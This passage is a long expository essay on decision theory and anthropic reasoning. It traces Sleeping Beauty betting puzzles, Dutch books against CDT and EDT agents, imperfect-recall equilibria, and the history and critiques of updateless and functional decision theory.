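The thirder who follows CDT and the halfer who follows EDT both pay up to 2/3, as the plan requires, so this puzzle alone is no reason to give up updating. The other two agents do worse. At a price of 0.60, the halfer who follows CDT turns down a ticket that would gain her an average of 0.10 per experiment. At 0.75, the thirder who follows EDT buys and loses an average of 0.125 per experiment.

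The thirder who follows EDT counts the second awakening twice. Tails should have double weight, because Beauty buys two tickets on tails and one on heads. A thirder doubles the probability of tails relative to heads, while a follower of EDT doubles the gain on tails. Someone who does both gives tails four times the weight of heads and will pay up to 4/5 per ticket. The halfer who follows CDT makes the opposite mistake by not counting the second awakening.

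Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of Dutch books, sets of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each awakening, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers all of these bets fair. If she takes them, she loses 5 either way, because on heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 20. A halfer who follows EDT avoids the sure loss by refusing the second bet, which she values at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5.

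In 2010 the philosopher Rachael Briggs added a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty wins 15 on heads or loses 15 on tails. At each awakening, she loses 20 on heads or wins 5 on tails. A thirder who counts both awakenings values the second bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0 and accepts it as fair. Again, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Briggs also proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against the other two agents, thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT. Both accept a bet exactly when

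the sum of P(world) × number of awakenings × payoff per awakening

is positive. Briggs compared them with an imaginary person who bets only once in each world, for stakes multiplied by the average number of awakenings. Any Dutch book against Beauty would also yield one against this person, who is an ordinary Bayesian and therefore immune.

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for this problem, so Hitchcock's bets don't count against them. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) points out that the literature always assumes Beauty should maximize expected value. She might instead want her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many experiments, a goal known as the Kelly criterion. Suppose she stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − *f* and tails multiplies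 it by (1 + *f*)². Growth is fastest when *f* is 1/3, which is also the best stake for a gambler who makes one bet and gives tails a probability of 2/3. But a halfer who follows EDT also counts both wagers and stakes the same amount, so this goal doesn't show whether halfers or thirders are right either.

### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer found that EDT can fail without this assumption, whether she is a halfer or a thirder about the probability of heads.

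In his example, Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

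| Second coin | Sunday's bet | Bets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is clearly good. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out only one of the four equally likely coin combinations, black followed by grey. Each of the other three includes exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders should agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. If she follows CDT, she values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it.

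If she follows EDT, she also considers what she would do in a black room. White and black play the same role in the experiment, so accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she would accept in a black one. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts, although a policy of accepting it loses 1/2 × 24 − 1/2 × 18 = 3 on average.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. The agent chooses for both white and black rooms while updating on the colour of the room she is in. Accepting in a black room costs her money only if the rooms are black and then grey, and she has ruled that out because her room is white. She therefore counts what her policy gains in black rooms but not what it loses there. She could avoid the mistake by treating her choice in black rooms as fixed, as CDT does, or by choosing for both colours together and keeping all four combinations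 in the calculation, as UDT does.

Something similar can happen in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. In Michael Titelbaum's version, Beauty sees a red or a blue piece of paper when she wakes. On heads she sees one colour, chosen at random, and on tails she sees a different colour each day, in random order. Although the colour is irrelevant to the coin, seeing red lets her rule out "heads, with blue on Monday", which leaves three equally likely worlds, one of them heads. By the usual halfer rule, her probability of heads falls to 1/3. If she follows EDT and expects to do the same on seeing blue, she will now pay 4/5 for the ticket. Some halfers reject the usual rule, which is partly why Conitzer used rooms, which are hard to disagree about.

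An agent who combines CDT with thirding avoids this difficulty. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that this combination maximizes planning-stage value in all additive games, where the total payoff is the sum of what the agent earns at each awakening. A halfer sometimes fails to. Thirding works for the ticket because the thirder values buying at 2/3 − *c* per awakening, and Beauty wakes 1.5 times per experiment on average. Multiplying the two gives 1 − 3*c*/2, the planning-stage value of buying.

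### A test that the best plan always passes

Many of the puzzles aren't additive. In the television-and-stereo game, for example, the value of one copy's prize depends on what the other copy wins. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), which introduced the absent-minded driver, gives a more general result for a single agent who makes several choices and can't tell some of the occasions apart. The agent must follow the same policy on all occasions that look alike, but may randomize separately each time.

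The agent's probability of being at a particular occasion is that occasion's share of all the matching ones that would come up if the agent followed the policy again and again. For Beauty, this gives thirding. The agent then assumes that it will keep to the policy on every other occasion, and asks whether a different action would be better on this one. If no change is an improvement, the policy passes the test. Aumann and colleagues used the same test for the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best policy always passes. Their proof supposes that it fails and derives a contradiction:

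1. If the policy fails, the agent would gain on average by switching from some action *a* to another action *b* on the present occasion alone.
2. Now change the policy itself by moving a tiny probability *e* from *a* to *b* on every occasion that looks the same.
3. The chance that this alters two choices in one run is proportional to *e*², which is negligible. The change in planning-stage value is therefore *e* times a sum over occasions, in which each term is how often the occasion comes up multiplied by the gain from switching there alone.
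4. The agent's probabilities are these frequencies rescaled to add up to one, so the sum is positive whenever the agent expects to gain. The altered policy is then better, and the original wasn't the best after all.

Halfer probabilities don't fit the last step. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrated this three years before Elga's paper, with an example that has the structure of Sleeping Beauty. Chance sends the agent left, where there is one decision, or right, where there are two. An agent that splits the probability evenly between left and right will accept a deal at each decision that pays $1.10 on the left and costs $1 on the right. It wins $1.10 half the time, but loses $2 the other half because it accepts the deal twice.

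Jessica Taylor applied the same reasoning to UDT in 2016. In Taylor's environments, an agent with no memory repeatedly receives an observation and then acts. Unlike Beauty in the original problem, the agent may observe different things at different times. Taylor showed that the best policy, which is the one UDT follows, is always consistent with CDT if the agent's probabilities come from SIA. The environments include Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, if the predictor works by simulating the agent.

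EDT has a matching result. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) discusses two versions of the test, and the best plan passes both. One version combines CDT with thirding. The other combines EDT with double-halving, under which Beauty still gives heads a probability of one half after learning that it is Monday. To avoid the problem with the coloured rooms, the EDT version assumes that an agent's choice gives no evidence about what it does in situations that look different. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

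### Passing the test is not enough

These theorems don't imply that an agent who updates will find the best plan, because worse plans can also pass, as Dai had pointed out about the driver. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that the policies consistent with CDT and thirding are exactly those where the slope of planning-stage value toward each possible action is zero or negative. A policy can meet this condition at a local maximum that falls short of the best plan, or even at a minimum.

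Yudkowsky's puzzle about green and red rooms has such a minor hill. Let *a* be the probability that each copy in a green room accepts the offer. The deal goes ahead only if all of them accept, so on heads its chance is *a* to the power of 18, and on tails it is *a*². The planning-stage value is therefore

6*a*¹⁸ − 26*a*²

This value is zero if everyone refuses and −$20 if everyone accepts. But if each copy accepts with probability 0.99, it falls to about −$20.48, because the good deal then falls through 17% of the time and the bad deal only 2% of the time. Any small change from always accepting therefore lowers the value, which is why accepting was one of the puzzle's two equilibria.

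The agent therefore needs a way to choose among the policies that pass. If it compares their planning-stage values, it is using UDT's criterion again. Piccione and Rubinstein did not claim that their test settled the matter. The test assumes that the agent's choice now has no bearing on its choices in identical situations. They found both this assumption and its opposite somewhat intuitive, but neither universally valid, though they called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior."

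The test does have a practical advantage. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* explains that finding the best plan in such games, or even one nearly as good, can be very hard, so it turns to equilibria as a less demanding goal. An agent that can't compare all its policies, as is usually the case with UDT1.1 too, may have to accept one that merely passes the test.

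### Perhaps you are the prediction

In the cases so far, the agent's choices have mattered to its other instances only through what each instance does. In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, they matter because of a prediction. A follower of CDT who updates normally takes both boxes and refuses to pay Omega. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines a defence of CDT that several people had already proposed. The defence is that if the predictor works by simulating you, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation.

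In Newcomb's problem, suppose you give each possibility a probability of one half. If you are the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in it. If you are real, it costs you a thousand. By the standards of CDT, taking one box is then better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The right probability of being the simulation is less obvious if the predictor is only 75% accurate. One way to model this is to have the predictor toss a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random without simulating anyone, and on tails, it simulates you and acts on the result. There is then one instance of you on heads and two on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4.

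With a million dollars at stake, the thirder and the halfer both take one box. If the closed box can contain only $2,500, taking one box is still the better plan, because it is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, and taking both is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. The thirder still takes one box, expecting a gain of 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167. The halfer calculates 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000, a loss of $125, and so takes both boxes.

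The same defence works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega simulates you being told that it landed tails. When you hear that it landed tails, you may be the real person in the tails world or the simulation in the heads world. There is one instance in each, so SIA gives each a probability of one half. Paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

This is the planning-stage value of paying. You pay even though you follow CDT and have updated on everything you know, because what Omega told you doesn't rule out heads. On this account, you are therefore not acting for the sake of a world you know isn't actual, which counterfactual mugging had seemed to require.

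The defence makes substantial assumptions, however. The simulation must care about the real person's money, because if it cares only about what happens to itself, it has no reason to pay. Omega must also be able to give the simulation every experience the real person has. If you notice anything that would be missing from a simulation, you know you are real, and under CDT you should keep the $100.

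A predictor can also work without simulating anyone, for example by studying your past behaviour or proving a theorem about your source code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with the prediction even then, because something certain to act exactly as you do may deserve the same treatment as an exact copy. They then ask how far this idea extends.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and her cooperation helps Dorothea only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

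1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

This formula describes a hypothetical case in which Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then does what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so as a thirder, Dorothea gives herself only a 1/7 chance of being real.

The best plan, cooperating about 88% of the time, passes the test and has an expected utility of about 2.19. Always defecting also passes, with an expected utility of about 2.08. So does cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available, with an expected utility of about 1.68. If Dorothea expects to follow that policy, she has no reason to depart from it, because the planning-stage value is flat at that point.

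Some relationships between the agent's policy and a prediction can't be described as a fixed number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues handle these by weighting each part of the world by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. If the responses are smooth, the best plan is always consistent with CDT under the resulting beliefs. "Best" here assumes that the prediction varies with the policy, as in EDT, so the best plan may differ from the policy a follower of CDT would want to commit to beforehand. For example, if the predictor relied on your DNA at birth, committing yourself as an adult would not affect the prediction.

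The method fails if a tiny change in policy can make a prediction jump. Cooper and colleagues proved that no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs can then make CDT consistent with the best plan in every case. They define a reasonable rule as one that gives some probability to being each exact copy of oneself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could never arise. Their results also require that the agent and everything that depends on it randomize independently each time they act.

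### Beliefs or bookkeeping

One reading of these results is that agents can keep updating, as long as they have the right beliefs about which instance they may be. Some arguments for thirding, such as Elga's, don't involve bets or plans. Combined with CDT, thirding never gives Beauty a reason to depart from the best plan, and it even explains why someone might pay Omega. On this reading, updating seemed to fail only because the agent didn't consider all the places where it might be.

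On the other reading, the probabilities are only a tool for calculating the plan. Thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT give the same price for Beauty's ticket, so we can't infer from the correct price which probability is true. The simulations are even less tied to the facts. Dorothea could imagine that Theodora runs four simulations each time and ignores one of them. This would lower her chance of being real from 1/7 to 1/9 without changing which policies pass. In a variant with a different formula, Cooper and colleagues use two sets of beliefs that support the same choice, one in which Dorothea has a 1/3 chance of being herself and another in which she has a 1/6 chance.

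*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends a more direct approach for AI systems and for teams whose members share a goal. The agent should judge a possible change by its effect on planning-stage value, even if it can control only its present choice. It then needs no beliefs about being in a situation that its policy would never lead to.

The first reading is persuasive for Sleeping Beauty, who does wake up more often on tails, and for a predictor that does run simulations. It is much less persuasive when the agent can see which instance it is. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin considers only the situations that match what she sees, she is certain which twin she is, and under CDT she defects. A twin who sees that her shoes are red would cooperate under CDT only if she gave some probability to being the twin in blue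 shoes. That probability may lead her to the best plan, but it is hard to call it a belief based on her evidence.

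## How the theory was received, and what happened to its anthropic origin

Dai has repeatedly given anthropic reasoning as his original reason for thinking about updateless decisions. The researchers who later did most to promote the idea argued for it with thought experiments about predictors and blackmailers instead. Dai listed his motives in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post. The list leaves out problems that came up only after he published the algorithm in August 2009, and its ten items fall into roughly four groups.

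| Subject | Problems on the list |
|---|---|
| Copies and observers | Sleeping Beauty; self-locating uncertainty in general; how to decide if all possible worlds exist; quantum immortality |
| Mathematics and computation | How to reason about unproved mathematics; how to allow for a universe that no computer could simulate |
| Agents and their goals | How an AI can care about the outside world and not just its own senses; what decisions are, and which consequences count |
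| Prediction and other agents | Newcomb's problem; the Prisoner's Dilemma |

Dai's list starts with Sleeping Beauty and self-locating uncertainty and ends with Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It omits counterfactual mugging, although Nesov had posted that problem five months before Dai posted his algorithm. The omission fits Dai's view that Nesov deserved the credit for the idea of not updating. Dai wrote the list from memory, and its order may mean nothing, but his old messages support it. The copying experiment dates from 1997, and in 1998 he was asking how to choose among all possible universes.

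One reader thought the list shouldn't include quantum immortality, the idea that you will always find yourself alive because some branch of a quantum universe always contains a survivor. The reader pointed out that CDT and EDT recommend the same choices as UDT once you know how much you care about each branch. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood how a decision could affect the wavefunction, the complete quantum description of the universe. He had even considered the theory that the wavefunction never changes and that, when you make a decision, you choose which branch your consciousness continues into.

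Another reader denied that copies were a real problem, arguing that an engineer who wires two robot arms in parallel uses one variable for both, and can do the same if each arm has its own controller in an identical state. The reader thought that philosophers who worry about how one controller can affect the other's arm are concerned with a detail of the wiring. Dai answered that his interest was mostly philosophical, and asked whether the reader would also dismiss the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory. The engineer's method is enough for the vaccine game, in which everyone knows how many copies there are, but it doesn't help with Sleeping Beauty, where the number of awakenings is uncertain and someone has to decide whether two identical gains are twice as good as one.

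### Copies without anthropics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, took up UDT as part of its work on reliable AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the institute's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Their main example in the section on decision theory is an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. They also ask what happens if the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or acts the same way only 98% of the time.

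But this game is not an anthropic problem. Each player knows that there are exactly two players and which payoff is its own, so neither needs to assign a probability to being one copy rather than the other. The copy is there to show that two decisions can be logically connected when neither causes the other.

Soares and Fallenstein used a blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to argue for ignoring observations. A researcher who can predict an AI's behaviour has made a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The AI can stop the virus by paying her $100 million, and she will release the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay. An AI that follows CDT pays once the virus is loose, so the researcher releases the virus. An AI with a policy of refusing to pay never faces the demand.

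They add that such an agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only the blackmailer's prediction, but they don't develop this into a theory of self-locating belief. They cite a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, John Hawthorne and Elga among earlier work on choosing whole policies, but for an infinite decision problem rather than for anything about Sleeping Beauty.

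*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) was MIRI's main presentation of these ideas to philosophers. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result. Like S in Dai's algorithm, it uses an observation only to identify which output it is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's 2009 post among the earlier work with similar ideas. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but that the choice of version makes no difference to the problems in the paper.

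None of the paper's nine numbered dilemmas requires an agent to work out which copy or awakening it is. They are a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, two versions of Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, Parfit's hitchhiker, two kinds of blackmail, a man trying to escape from Death, and a choice between $1 and $100 that cosmic rays might disturb.

The second version of Newcomb's problem, originally Drescher's, best supports not updating. Both boxes are transparent. Box A always contains $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that you would take B alone if you saw it was full. You would take both boxes if B were empty, whatever you do when it is full. Suppose you see that it is full.

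| On seeing B full | If the predictor is right (99%) | If she is wrong (1%) | Planning-stage value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | B is empty: $1,000 | B is full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because you can see the million and taking the other box adds a thousand. Followers of FDT take only B, so they nearly always find it full. Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for siding with FDT. First, you would have committed yourself to taking only B if you could. Second, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, and a rational person shouldn't have to pay to avoid information. The third and most important reason is that agents who take only B end up richer.

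The last reason may explain why prediction puzzles suited the paper better. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to compare theories by the average utility agents would gain if they faced the same problem repeatedly. Each agent's winnings are clear in Newcomb's problem, but in Sleeping Beauty the average depends on whether one counts experiments or awakenings. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong kept Sleeping Beauty central to the subject, but had to state the copies' values before deriving any choice.

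### A philosopher's review

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published parts of his referee report on the paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz thought it made a significant point but was unclear and overlooked similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. He didn't discuss Sleeping Beauty or how to count observers, which is unsurprising given the paper's examples.

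Schwarz's main disagreement was about blackmail. Suppose someone can ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz considered it insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed, even if people who refuse may be less likely to face blackmail. He admitted that neither side could prove its answer from neutral premises.

FDT doesn't always recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case in which the secret would cost you $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is better than paying. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. With a demand of $1, FDT recommends refusing only if her error rate is below one in a million. When a reader raised this point, Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could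 be that reliable, and that refusing would still be wrong.

Schwarz also questioned whether followers of FDT really do better. Among people who see that box B is full, those who take both boxes leave with more. FDT looks better only if we also count how people came to be in that position. He didn't think average success over a population was the right test, though he allowed that an engineer might care about it. Such an engineer could instead build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others.

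His example is a woman and her clone who have been arrested. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the woman minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone keeps silent, they serve two years in total if the woman also keeps silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, even under CDT.

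This is a good answer for many ordinary cases of cooperation, but shared values don't always solve the problem. A woman who expects her clone to confess has no reason to keep silent, so both might still confess. The copies in Dai's 2002 television game also shared all their preferences, yet could settle on the worse prizes.

One of Schwarz's examples is close to an anthropic puzzle. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that FDT tells you to have them. A reader objected that your father's choice can't have been the same, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that you need only have reason to believe it was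 the same. He used the example to show that followers of FDT can live worse lives, but the example is odd because an FDT agent, like a UDT agent, doesn't treat its own existence as settled.

The question of which observer you are also came up in the comments. A defender of FDT had argued that a person facing blackmail might be a hypothetical version of themselves in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that no choice of his could make him merely hypothetical. His certainty is reasonable if the blackmailer studies your letters and past behaviour, but much less so if she runs a detailed simulation of you. In that case, even a follower of CDT may have a reason to refuse.

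In November 2022 another reader gave Schwarz an example with several instances and no predictor. An aeroplane has three identical autopilots, and a circuit follows the majority. Each autopilot's output matters only if the other two disagree, which means something has broken and the plane should land at the nearest airport. Under CDT, an autopilot that considers only the case where its output matters will vote to land on every flight.

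Schwarz thought a better circuit would avoid this, but then replaced the autopilots with three human pilots who have the same data and vote on whether to continue. Intuitively they should continue, and EDT implies the same, but CDT seems to imply that each should vote to land. He found this perplexing, and noted that the case would be fairly easy to set up. It is more realistic than the problem with transparent boxes, and closer to what Dai had been thinking about before 2009.

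Schwarz was one reviewer responding to one paper, so his silence about anthropics doesn't show what other philosophers thought about the subject. Briggs, Conitzer and others studied how Sleeping Beauty should bet, but they were mainly comparing causal decision theory with evidential decision theory.

### What should a copied person expect?

Some people on LessWrong doubted that UDT had solved the anthropic problem that had motivated it. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor, called it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, because the theory "mostly pushes the problem under the rug." Dai replied that he had openly said UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones.

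Slepnev could not accept that such problems have no definite answer. Suppose you take part in many experiments that split you into several observers. Over time, you will see some results more often than others. Slepnev wanted to know what determines these frequencies. They might depend on the thickness of the silicon in the computers that run the observers, or only on the algorithms. You can use UDT to decide how to act in either case, but not to predict what you will see.

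Dai replied with an experiment in which the frequency you remember is a bad guide to action. Each round goes as follows:

1. The experimenter takes a person called A0 and makes two copies, B0 and C0. None of them knows which one they are.
2. Each guesses either "I am A" or "I am not A", and then learns the answer.
3. The experimenter makes one further copy of each person, and gives a slice of cake to the further copy of anyone who guessed correctly.
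4. The experimenter deletes everyone except A0, who goes on to the next round.

After a hundred rounds, the surviving A0 remembers being A every time, so on that evidence the right guess is "I am A". But the three people in each round reason alike, so only one gets cake if they guess "I am A", and two do if they guess "I am not A". Dai concluded that the observed frequency might not be very relevant.

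Slepnev said that changing the frequency by killing observers was cheating. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills you on heads, you will remember only tails for as long as you survive, but before each toss you should still expect heads half the time. Dai asked whether it would help to bring the deleted people back and average the frequencies they remember. Someone deleted in round 100 remembers being A in 99 rounds out of 100, so over many rounds the average still approaches 1. Slepnev preferred to count the occasions on which somebody learns their label, and the label is A on a third of them. He acknowledged that this method might be wrong too.

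Dai's experiment is an argument against using a survivor's memories to define what to expect, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to expect. Slepnev's figure of one third also supports the guess that wins more cake, so his way of counting and Dai's way of choosing lead to the same guess here.

Another participant thought that there was no single set of frequencies to explain, since some copies see orderly results and others see chaos, or even secret messages in Morse code. An outsider could say exactly which copies remember what, and the participant did not see what further fact Slepnev wanted. Slepnev answered that an ordinary coin toss also splits observers, in a sense, and yet we see heads about half the time. The participant said that the orderly copies are more probable by our starting probabilities. Slepnev replied that if those probabilities are only in his head, he should be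 able to win the lottery by changing them, and if they are out in the world, they amount to an objective quantity of existence, which Dai had wanted to do without.

Slepnev had the stronger argument in this exchange. We test theories by comparing their predictions with what we see, and UDT alone provides no way to do this when a theory implies many observers who see different things. Finney had raised the same difficulty ten years earlier. Slepnev's opponent also conceded that UDT had avoided some problems about learning by not treating observations as knowledge.

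### Values that point to "me"

Most people care more about themselves than about others, but nothing in UDT's utility function marks anyone as "me". *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* illustrates this problem by imagining a benevolent creator who programs people to pay at most a certain price for a lottery ticket. If everyone wants the greatest total, the creator shares that goal and chooses 2/3, the same price as in the incubator problem. If they are selfish, their goals differ, so the creator can't share them all and has nothing to maximize.

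Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, described three ways to build a selfish agent:

1. Its utility depends only on what it perceives, as in AIXI, an idealized learning agent that maximizes a reward signal.
2. Its utility depends on the world and never changes, but includes a detailed description of the agent, which its designer wrote when creating it.
3. It starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

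The first and third kinds of agent refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The third refuses because it stops caring about the person in the heads world as soon as it sees tails. Both would therefore want to change themselves in advance. The second kind avoids this, but humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

A comment on the post gives an example that involves copying but no predictor or counterfactual world. Someone is about to copy you, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, you want that copy to choose the 2 units, since either copy may be your future self. Once the copy exists, it is selfish and takes the 1 unit.

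One reply was that people don't need a description of themselves because they can point to themselves instead. A number in a computer's memory may refer to a position on that computer's disk. It leads to the right data only because it is on the same machine, and it still works if someone moves the machine. Similarly, your brain can value "this person" without knowing any details. This explains how humans can be selfish, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If you copy the computer and then change the files on one disk, the same number leads to different data on each machine. Likewise, after you copy a person, "this person" refers to a different person in each brain.

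In a later discussion, another contributor suggested evaluating the selfish utility function with "me" referring to each instance in turn, then adding up the results. In the example with the two copies, taking the pleasure for oneself is then worth 1 + 0 and giving it to the other is worth 0 + 2, so the copy gives up its unit, as you had hoped. The sum doesn't depend on which instance is "me", so an agent with UDT can use it.

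But somebody who is already selfish may not want to adopt the new function. In the case discussed, a person sees a bomb in the left-hand of two boxes. A predictor who simulates people puts the bomb there only if she expects them to take the right-hand box, and the simulation sees a bomb too. A selfish person may reason that if they are the simulation, they will vanish whatever they choose, and if they are real, the left-hand box will kill them, so they take the right-hand box. Before opening their eyes, they would have preferred to commit to the left-hand box, so that the predictor would leave the bomb out. But they can object that they made no such commitment, and that the right-hand box is the rational choice given what they care about now. If they switched to the new function, they would no longer be selfish in the same way, and might find the new way alien.

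Dai had seen a similar choice in 2011. An AI of the third kind would freeze its present values to stop them changing again. A human might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo the changes. But anyone who undoes all of them, back to before their first observation, is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know which choice was right, and thought selfishness might be as philosophically difficult as altruism.

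### Dai's second thoughts

By September 2023 Dai was "really not sure" whether UDT was even on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven unsolved problems, two of which come from the theory's anthropic origin. One is that indexical values, such as selfish ones, are not reflectively consistent, and UDT deals with them only by assuming that the agent has none. The other concerns the claim that different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences. Dai wrote that this "seems to sidestep the problem", and asked where such preferences come from.

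This is close to what Slepnev had said in 2011. Dai said in the comments that he had no particular reason to think the claim was wrong, but that the problem would remain unsolved until someone found the right preferences or showed that there was no fact about which were right. He added that people don't have a good record of solving ethical problems.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy was more optimistic. She thought that an agent that doesn't care about its copies is irrational, like someone who plans to save money but spends it every payday. In both cases, different instances of one person disagree, and a rational agent should be able to resolve this by negotiating with itself. However, the comparison assumes that copies have the same interest in agreeing as one person's selves at different times, and a selfish copy would deny this. Kosoy's own theory had what she called bizarre implications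 for anthropics. One way to accept them was to hold that experiences worse than death don't matter, but she disliked that option.

Another contributor proposed that copies should act in the interests of the original. In counterfactual mugging, a simulation would then pay for the sake of the real person. Dai's 1997 copying experiment has a clear original, but a reader pointed out that some cases do not.

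Several of Dai's other problems concern agents with different goals. An agent can gain by committing before others have worked out what it will do. If all the agents know this, each has a reason to commit before thinking properly. Another problem challenges the claim that followers of UDT do better. Suppose that 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, and that they are paired for a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing who follows which theory. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The followers of UDT do best to cooperate, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected, but the followers of CDT defect and score higher on average.

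- A follower of UDT gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.
- A follower of CDT gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

A follower of CDT in this population does not want to change, which Dai thought removed a major argument for UDT. Some readers were unimpressed, arguing that it is always an advantage if others wrongly think your choice is linked to theirs, just as it is to cheat without anyone noticing. Kosoy added that no theory can do best against every opponent. For example, any sensible driver playing chicken against a rock swerves, and the rock wins. Dai replied that CDT, unlike a rock, is a decision theory.

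Dai suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented UDT as a source of new puzzles rather than as a clear advance. He soon decided this criticism was unfair, because he had seen drafts of the institute's papers and didn't remember objecting. In the early days, UDT had seemed to solve anthropic reasoning, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between twins and Newcomb's problem, and nobody knew that the remaining problems would stay open for so long. By the time he made these remarks, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress.

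*Disentangling four motivations*, a LessWrong post from November 2023, asks what could persuade someone who isn't already an updateless agent to act like one. Its author wanted reasons that don't assume the conclusion, since the updateless choice is, roughly by definition, one that looks bad from the agent's current perspective. Someone who expects to have copies tomorrow has such a reason today, because a plan that covers all the copies serves what they already want, but a selfish copy who wakes up without having made a plan still needs a reason to act updatelessly.
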